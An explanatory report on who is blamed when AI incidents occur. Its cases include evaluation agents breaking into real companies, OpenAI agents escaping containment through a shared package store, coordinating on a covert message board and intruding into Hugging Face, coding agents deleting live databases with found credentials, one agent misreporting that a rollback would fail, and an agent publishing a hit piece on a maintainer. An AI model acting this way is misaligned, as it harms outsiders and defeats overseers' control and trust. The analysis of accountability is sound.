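# Operator Negligence or Autonomous AI Behaviour: How AI Incidents Are Explained and Who Is Held Accountable

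## What does it mean to blame the operator, or to blame the AI?

When an AI system causes harm, people usually attribute it either to the humans who built, tested, secured or supervised the system, or to what the system itself did. This disagreement became pressing in 2026, when several AI models being trained or tested broke into the computers of uninvolved organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one of those break-ins, which can be summarized in two ways. The first is that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Irregular, an outside testing firm, left a security test connected to the internet but told the model it had no connection. The second is that the model went looking for a fictional company, found a real one whose web address matched the name, and broke in.

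On the other account, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had reason to think was real, as it noted in its written reasoning. It did not stop, and its four attempts gave it login credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.

Both accounts are accurate. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic combined them, attributing its incidents to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". An *operator explanation* attributes an incident mainly to human decisions about set-up, access, security or supervision. A *model explanation* attributes it mainly to the model's own dispositions, such as a tendency to persist with a task despite likely harm. Press coverage of the same events used both explanations. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traced every incident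 to a contractor's misconfiguration, while the technology site TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue".

### The basic vocabulary

Opus 4.7 was working as an *agent*, taking many actions in a row through software tools without a person approving each one. Developers normally test agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems. The test was a *capture-the-flag exercise*, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An agent that attacks the practice system is therefore doing as asked, until it attacks a system outside the exercise.

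Anthropic ran the test without its usual *safeguards*, the filters and monitors it adds around a released model, because it wanted to measure what the model could do unaided. The model still had its safety training.

*Misalignment* means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, as when a coding model edits the tests instead of fixing the program. That example can be blamed on the person who wrote a flawed scoring rule or on the model that exploited it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, distinguishes reward hacking from deception, which induces false beliefs, and from unauthorised action, which goes beyond the permission someone gave. The Opus 4.7 case looks most like unauthorised action.

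Much of the evidence about why a model acted comes from its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The second account above depends on that text, which can omit or misdescribe what drives an action. Anthropic revised its explanation of its incidents in September 2026 partly because it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

### Who counts as the operator

The operator is whoever was running the AI system when the incident happened, and this is often more than one party. In the Opus 4.7 case, Irregular built the test environment, Anthropic supplied the model and the instructions, and the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 the same summer, it was the operator as an outside evaluator, and it had deliberately opened the internet connection. A customer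 can also be the operator, such as a business that runs an agent on its own files.

Writers use "operator" for different people. In older work on automation, an operator is usually a worker at a control panel. Lemieux and Abouzeid reserve the term for the party running an agent already in use, and list developers and evaluation partners separately. "Operator error" can therefore mean a technician's slip or a company's decision, so readers have to check which is meant.

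Blaming the model does not rule out human responsibility either, because a model's dispositions come from training. The developer chooses the training tasks, decides what counts as success and judges when the model is fit to use. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning in its worst incident and found no single root cause, but it found that adding more training tasks aimed at alignment reduced the behaviour in a separate test. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that any preventive measure aimed at the model is really a duty of its developer.

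The dispute is largely over which human decisions mattered, those made in training the model or those made in setting up a particular run. Both explanations point to the same company if the developer is also the operator. But if the operator is a customer, they point to different companies, and each has an obvious interest in blaming the other.

### Four questions inside one word

"Blame" runs together four questions. Who performed the act? What caused it? Who should have prevented it? Who must pay?

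The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a similar separation in the 1960s between four senses of the word "responsible". *Hart on Responsibility* retells his story of a sea captain whose role made him responsible for the safety of his passengers. The captain got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. Hart's other two senses concern whether a person has the mental capacity to answer for their conduct and whether they are liable for it. The captain protests that winter storms were responsible, but a storm can be responsible only as a cause and can't be held liable.

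Who performed the act is usually the easiest of the four to settle. Opus 4.7 issued the commands, and no person directed them. Even so, people may describe a company as doing what its AI did. The programmer Willison (2026), for example, wrote of a related intrusion that "OpenAI accidentally exploited Hugging Face".

Cause is harder to assign, because an incident has many causes and several of them may be necessary. Without the open connection, the model could not have reached a real company. Anthropic thinks the model would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. It also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attack. If the fictional company had had a more unusual name, the model would not have been led to a real one. A model that stopped on recognising a real target would have ended the incident earlier,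 with less damage. Anyone who calls one of these "the root cause" is choosing among them, usually based on what looks abnormal or easiest to fix.

There can also be strong evidence that an AI agent acted but little evidence of why. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence in each separately for the incidents they studied. They gave thirteen of the sixteen entries in their table an unqualified "high" for confidence that an autonomous agent had acted, but only one a "high" for confidence in the stated reason. That entry was an academic pricing experiment, where researchers could vary the conditions.

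The question of prevention concerns duties and powers that existed before the event. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign responsibility for prevention according to each party's position: the developer shapes and monitors the agent, the evaluation partner controls the environment, and a platform such as a software registry controls what strangers may upload. They assign none to the model because it controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct. The power to prevent a harm does not always bring a duty to do so. For example, a victim does not have a duty to block an intrusion merely because it could have.

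A company can take full responsibility for preventing incidents without deciding who is to blame for them. Anthropic wrote that many factors contributed to its incidents but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers call this a blameless postmortem, a review meant to find fixes rather than culprits.

Finally, who pays can be settled even when blame cannot be assigned. Insurance spreads a loss over many people, and some legal rules make a manufacturer compensate victims without proof of fault. The model cannot pay because it owns nothing.

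### Mistake, negligence and recklessness

Attributing an incident to the operator does not by itself imply negligence, because the operator may have made an ordinary mistake, an error that a reasonably careful person could still have made. Negligence, in law, is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Recklessness goes further, because the person knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason.

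An engineer who tests every known route out of a sandbox but misses one because the supplier's diagram was wrong has made a mistake. If the engineer tests no routes, although testing is normal in the trade, "negligence" begins to fit. If a colleague points out the open route and the engineer starts the run anyway because a deadline is near, "recklessness" fits. "Misconfiguration" describes the state of the equipment, so it is compatible with all three cases. It does not fit the UK institute's test, where the open connection was a deliberate choice, and the question there is whether that choice was reasonable.

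Negligence raises an old puzzle about why we should blame people for something that never crossed their minds. The philosopher Joseph Raz's answer, which Greenberg examines in *What does it say about me*, is that people are responsible for what results when their powers of rational agency work or malfunction within their "domain of secure competence", roughly the things they can count on themselves to do. For a security firm, that includes checking whether a network is sealed, but it may not include, for anyone, foreseeing what a new model will do once it gets out. On this view, it is easier to blame the operator for its part in an incident like Anthropic's than to blame the developer for its part in shaping the model, even if the model's disposition is more alarming than the operator's lapse.

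Anthropic also applies the word "recklessness" to its models, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In law, the word concerns a person's awareness of risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid take Anthropic's label to name a pattern of behaviour and make no claim about a mind behind it, which seems the safer reading.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) worried that learning machines would cause harms for which no person is fairly responsible. He ties responsibility to control, so it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from maker to user because it specifies what the machine will do. A candle has no written manual, but people share an understanding of how candles behave. Someone who burns down a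 house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. Its maker may be able to prove that the learning method tends towards short waits overall, but neither the maker nor the building's manager could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Such errors are not defects in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility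 cannot bridge.

Matthias's argument only partly fits today's language models. His hardest cases are machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, whereas a model under evaluation normally keeps the same internal settings from run to run, and its developer can test it thousands of times beforehand. His point that nobody can simply read what a neural network has learned applies better, because people have to infer a model's dispositions from tests, and tests miss things. Before disclosing any of its incidents, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", but by its later account, its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed.

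One reply to Matthias accepts that there is a responsibility gap but denies that it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the most careful version of this reply to Simpson and Müller in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible, both for each person and in total. Society could tolerate harm from AI on the same terms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because engineers have a settled standard of reasonable care for bridges, while the standard for AI is still being debated. Letting technical experts set that standard also risks having them judge their own work.

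They themselves reply that Matthias described only one of four gaps. His concerns *culpability*, which is blame for a wrong that someone did with intention, knowledge or control. *Moral accountability* is the duty to explain one's reasons to others. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program and cannot tell the patient how it reached its result fails in this duty. *Public accountability* is the duty of public officials to explain their actions to a public forum, which becomes difficult when a government buys its decision-making software from a firm that keeps the workings secret. *Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals, and it goes unmet when engineers or managers do not think of it as theirs.

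The division matters because one kind of responsibility can be missing while the others still apply. Even if nobody at Anthropic or Irregular deserved blame, both could still owe the affected companies an explanation and have a duty to seal the next test properly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harm through the small contributions of so many people that no individual seems to be at fault.

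Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that unpredictability can be a ground for blame as well as an excuse, which is their strongest objection to Matthias. A manager who puts a vehicle on the public road, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, is culpable for that decision even if the eventual crash surprises everyone. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure that the argument applies to technology developers who have little say in management decisions. It also requires someone to have known of the general kind of danger, so part of the responsibility gap remains for behaviour that no one had reason to expect.

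Matthias himself kept looking for remedies. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal form of responsibility for such machines. By the time The Irish Times (2023) profiled him, he was arguing that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, which is very different from saying that nobody can be held responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

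The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human is often held morally and legally responsible despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed "human error", and operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the operators were working from wrong information because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes. Elish observes that "human error" generally means the operator's error, although designers' errors are also human errors.

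Rules can also determine in advance that blame will fall on the operator. After ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot functions correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. That leaves the pilot as the only remaining component that could have failed, even though decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly after long passive monitoring.

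The case closest to present-day AI is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene. *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reported that, a year later, Uber had been cleared of criminal liability but the driver could still be charged with vehicular manslaughter.

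The nearest human is sometimes at fault. The Uber driver, for example, may have been watching a television programme. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and she thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot be held accountable to society in any useful way. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and blame went to the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians. The harm had come to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. Crumple zones therefore have to be demonstrated case by case, by comparing how much control a person had with how much blame that person received. Elish expects them to form mostly soon after a publicised accident, which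 is a reason to be wary of early explanations.

Her argument does not fit the incidents of 2026 neatly. Her operators are individuals with little power over the systems they watch. In Anthropic's tests, no worker was at the controls, and the operators were companies with wide control over the set-up. An operator explanation that names those companies' decisions is close to the opposite of a crumple zone. It starts to resemble one when the blame falls on a weaker party, such as a junior engineer, a contractor, or a customer who believed the product was safe. Paganini's account, for example, attributed the misconfiguration to the testing partner alone, where Anthropic had described a misunderstanding between the two firms.

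Santoni de Sio and Mecacci endorse a design requirement that would guard against both impunity and scapegoating. Each relevant action of a system should be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design, development and use who understands what the system can and cannot do and knows they may have to answer for what it does. The Uber driver had to answer for the car but had little say over its software. In Anthropic's tests the difficulty was more basic, because for months neither company knew the connection was open.

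## Whom have companies blamed when AI products failed in ordinary use?

Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber test car, with negligent homicide in 2020, more than two years after the car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

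### What the Tempe investigators found

Federal investigators had by then found many problems at Uber. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its label for her, from vehicle to bicycle to "other", and each time it treated her as a new object with no past positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its drivers sometimes met people crossing there.

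The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false. By then the crash was unavoidable, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the force of the impact.

The NTSB found that Vasquez was streaming a video throughout the trip and looked up about a second before impact. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a second phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. But the car's factory-fitted braking system, which Uber had switched off to avoid radar interference, might also have prevented the death. When a British test laboratory re-created the crash, a standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

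The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. That ranking is difficult to reconcile with the rest of its findings. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, and faulted Uber for not guarding against it. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the actions of both the software and the driver were "symptoms of a deeper problem".

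The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Its finding about Vasquez still reached the public as a statement of blame. LAist reported it as "the main cause" next to a prosecutor's remark that she "had one job and one job only".

The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family. Uber also told investigators that its new software would have braked in time. Vasquez was partly at fault, since she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But she alone faced criminal charges for a failure that her employer had made more likely, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

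### Blaming an employee or a user

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. One of these replies went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every user's question. The change, made at about 3:15 in the morning, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduced. This is a pure operator explanation, and a believable one, because a model with an instruction to raise a topic will usually raise it.

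By calling the change to the prompt "unauthorized", xAI narrowed the blame from the company to one person. It never said who that was, as Cheddar noted, or what happened to the staff involved. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had "circumvented" its review process and promised checks to prevent employees from altering the prompt without review. The promise implies that an employee could previously alter it without review.

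xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier episode, in February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025). Two such changes in about three months look more like the result of weak control, which was xAI's responsibility to fix, than bad luck. xAI later published Grok's prompts, so outsiders could at least read the instructions. The episode harmed X's users, who had not asked for any of this, and xAI's reputation.

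Amazon also blamed its own staff, attributing an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, to "user error, not AI error". The Financial Times reported in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, that the interruption affected one AWS system and lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* said the interruption mainly affected China.

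An AWS spokesperson blamed an outage involving Amazon's Kiro coding tool on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Gizmodo reported that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and described the problem as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

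Amazon is right that Kiro could not have deleted anything without the permissions. But calling Kiro's involvement a "coincidence" also implies that an engineer with the same permissions and the same job would have been about as likely to wipe the environment, which seems doubtful. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent chose a drastic fix, and the loose permissions let it carry the fix out.

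The unnamed sources' account instead suggests that managers were at fault for pushing the tools before the checks were ready. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the sources said that the tools had the same permissions as staff and that nobody had given the tools' work the approval that a person's work would normally need. They added that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI at least weekly. One called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards".

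Amazon made the tool, employed the engineers and ran the system, so its reply could not shift responsibility outside the company. But it could protect the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells. If a customer had the same accident and Amazon gave the same reply, the customer would be the "user" at fault and would bear the loss.

### Blaming the product or the model

Replit, whose AI agent builds software from users' instructions, blamed its own product. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin had been building an app with the agent for nine days when it deleted a live database of executive contacts, even though he had ordered a "code freeze", meaning no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and offered a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

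That sentence is an admission that a customer's agent should not have been able to reach live data by accident, whatever the customer told it. Replit therefore began separating development databases from live ones automatically and started work on a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin recovered his data manually, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. The Stack, a technology news site, was unsympathetic to him for believing the agent and called the affair a social media storm "in a vibe-coded teacup", alluding to "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI. An article quoted at length in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* was gentler, suggesting that such users may overestimate what agents can do. Some of the blame thus shifted towards the customer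 after the supplier had accepted it. It is fair to expect a user to keep backups, but it seems less fair to expect him to know that the agent was wrong about its supplier's recovery tools.

In a February 2026 incident, there was no company to respond. An account named "crabby-rathbun" offered a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the request because the code clearly came from an AI. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him, as Willison described at the time. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media.

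Shambaugh did not know whose agent had published a hit piece on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he called the episode a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, listed an "Unknown deployer" and an "Unknown large language model". The model's behaviour was the only explanation available because no person could be named.

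The operator came forward anonymously within days and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent had its own accounts and ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, and the operator switched it among several AI models. He apologised but said he had not asked for the post or read it before it went out.

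If that is true, it supports blaming the model for the attack itself and the operator for the conditions around it. He let an agent publish under its own name and assigned nobody to read what it published. His statement is also convenient for him and hard for outsiders to check. Air Canada had tried a similar defence when it denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice. Rotating the models made the post even harder to trace, because no developer could be sure from the text that its model had written it.

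Shambaugh bore the consequences. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance analysts, observed that he gave up much of his privacy by telling the story. The technology site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about him that contained quotations an AI had made up.

### PocketOS, step by step

On Friday 24 April 2026, the popular AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a company that hosts software for others. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway answered the following week with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts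 disagree about fault but agree on most of the events.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where programmers test changes on a copy of the system. It ran into a credential mismatch, in effect a failed login. It looked for another credential and found a token, a stored password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to tell Railway to delete a volume, the storage unit that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds.

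Several human decisions had to come first:

1. PocketOS let the agent run commands without a person approving each one. Anyone who read this command could have refused it.
2. PocketOS created a token with access to its whole Railway account, although it needed the token only for managing web addresses.
3. PocketOS kept that token in a file the agent could read.
4. Railway designed a token-creation process that gave, by Crane's account, no warning of how much power the token carried.
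5. Railway let programs delete a volume immediately, while a person who did so through its website had 48 hours to undo it.
6. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and whatever guardrails were active did not stop this one.
7. Anthropic trained and released a model that would, in these conditions, take the steps below.

Someone must also have set up the logins that did not match, but neither account explains how that happened.

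The deletion depended on these actions by the model as well:

1. It tried to repair the mismatch itself when it could have stopped and asked.
2. It searched beyond the files for its task and found the token.
3. It used the token for something PocketOS had never meant it to do.
4. It chose deletion as the repair.
5. It did not check whether the volume held live data.
6. It sent the command.

If any one of these had been absent, the database would probably have survived or been easy to restore. This is least certain for the token's scope. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that some tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that "the path of least resistance" led to the broadest kind. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab's list includes no ordinary token that can manage web addresses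 but cannot delete anything. A token limited to the testing environment would presumably have failed to delete a live volume, but one limited to the live environment might have worked as well as the token the agent found.

It is also unclear how an agent working in the testing environment came to delete a live volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect "staging only". Crane presented that text as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". It deserves less weight than a confession, because an explanation written afterwards is no more reliable than a chain of thought. Replit's agent had been just as definite when it wrongly said that a rollback would not work.

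Even the rule that the agent admitted breaking did not quite cover what it did. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but this command went to a hosting company. A sensible person would have seen that the rule's purpose covered both, so it is fair to criticise the model. But the case also shows how much PocketOS and Cursor relied on a written instruction, rather than a technical restriction, to prevent destructive commands.

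Crane drew the same lesson about instructions in general: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He blamed Cursor and Railway and left the model's responsibility for a later article. He mentioned his own decisions mainly to explain them, writing that he would never have stored the token if he had known how much access it gave. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used a "legacy endpoint", an old route into Railway's system that lacked the delay (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Cooper mentioned the model first, the customer's token second and Railway's own software last. Railway nonetheless added the 48-hour delay within days, changing the only one of the three that was wholly its own.

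Many readers online blamed Crane. The French technology site Numerama quoted one of them in its headline, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026). Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed none from either. The article also described Cursor as Railway's product, treating two of the companies whose shares of the blame were in dispute as one.

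On Sunday, Railway restored the data from separate disaster copies within half an hour of Cooper getting involved. Crane had believed that his newest usable backup was three months old, because Railway kept customers' backups in the same volume as the data. Before the data was restored, the rental firms, which had chosen neither the agent nor the host, spent a Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, while Crane rebuilt reservations from payment histories and emails.

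### When the customer sets the permissions

Within days, Railway protected all its customers by adding a delay to one route into its system. PocketOS could have protected itself by keeping the token elsewhere, but it had little reason to until it knew what the token could do. Training a model to stop and ask takes longer and may not work every time. These differences are a good reason to start the repairs with Railway, the host, but they do not settle who was most at fault.

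When a customer "sets the permissions", they choose from options the supplier has decided to offer, and the supplier also decides which option is easiest to pick. Replit controlled both the options and the choice, because its own service connected the agent to live data, and it immediately accepted the blame. In the PocketOS case, the customer made the choice and Railway decided the options, and each side emphasized the other's decision. The operator of the matplotlib agent had far more freedom than Crane or Lemkin, and he avoided most of the personal consequences by staying anonymous.

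The supplier and onlookers can therefore easily blame the customer who chose the permissions, while the model's developer can stay out of the dispute. Crane expected critics to say he should have used a better model, and pointed out that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship. These few cases may exaggerate how often customers dispute the blame, since they became public mostly because somebody complained, and customers who quietly accept the blame go unreported.

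Blaming the customer is fairest when the customer knew what the agent could reach and had a practical way to restrict it. A software company may meet both conditions, but many people who now use agents on their own computers do not, and they tend to treat an instruction as a restriction. Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction, as was the order a developer reportedly gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in September 2026 to change only a test copy of a project. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent misread a Windows shortcut that joined one folder to another, then deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds.

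The customer's choices can also be hard to separate from the AI company's. A month earlier, a developer testing safeguards against deletion gave an agent access to his files, and it deleted his 700-gigabyte home directory. Anthropic's software had automatically switched him to a different model beforehand, which may have contributed to the loss, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

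In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that he recovered them only because Dropbox, the file-storage service, kept older versions where Claude could not reach them.

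## Was OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face a security lapse or a model failure?

PocketOS, Railway and Cursor could each blame somebody else. That was much harder for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI had trained the models and was also their operator, running them on its own computers in its own security test. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI did a poor job of training the models or of containing them.

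The intrusion was both a security lapse and a model failure. Training left the agents willing to attack outsiders for the sake of a test score. Weak containment let them reach Hugging Face, and weak monitoring meant that OpenAI took about a week to find out.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The trouble began in training. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, on 8 May the company unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents without internet access. The agent tried unsuccessfully to get out through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let its agents use in place of the internet. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.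 They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

On 26 May agents exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled security incidents still did not know about the board in July.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks that each require the agent to use one specified flaw, gained administrator rights over the package store. OpenAI had another chance to stop the test the next day, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic. Responders correctly traced the traffic to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and a way into the wider network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

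On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed and crashed the store. Responders then found that agents had taken it over. The responders rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and, as a side effect, erased the board. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

By the next day agents had found a new way onto the internet and started a new board. On 10 July one of them found publicly exposed, working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts and shared them. Over the next three days agents used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers, gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copy some internal data and four private code repositories.

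Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

A monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, after the agents had turned to the company's internal research systems. The attack on Hugging Face had not triggered the alarm. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and discovered that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

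### What OpenAI named as the causes

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and models that were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". It had switched off the usual safeguards deliberately, to measure what the models could do at full strength, and the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI called these findings preliminary. They included nothing about the warnings in May and June, and the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

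The August account is much fuller. Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), lists four patterns of misalignment. The human causes appear in scattered places in the accompanying technical report, often as the reason for a change OpenAI has since made.

| Model side | Human side |
|---|---|
| **Reward hacking.** Agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. | **Safeguards.** OpenAI ran the test without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that it uses in its products. |
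| **Persistence.** Agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. | **Monitoring.** OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning concentrated on internal coding work and left research tests like this one largely uncovered. |
| **Unauthorised communication.** Agents that should have worked alone shared discoveries and divided up the work. | **Isolation.** Those agents all used one package store, which had an internet connection of its own. |
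| **Borrowed goals.** Agents took on aims that other agents posted, including some they had doubts about. | **Escalation.** Staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn what they meant. |

OpenAI's best evidence is about its agents' persistence. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and it allowed some of them far more than its products offer. An agent with a hopeless task, a very large budget and no tendency to stop kept trying until it found something OpenAI had not meant it to find.

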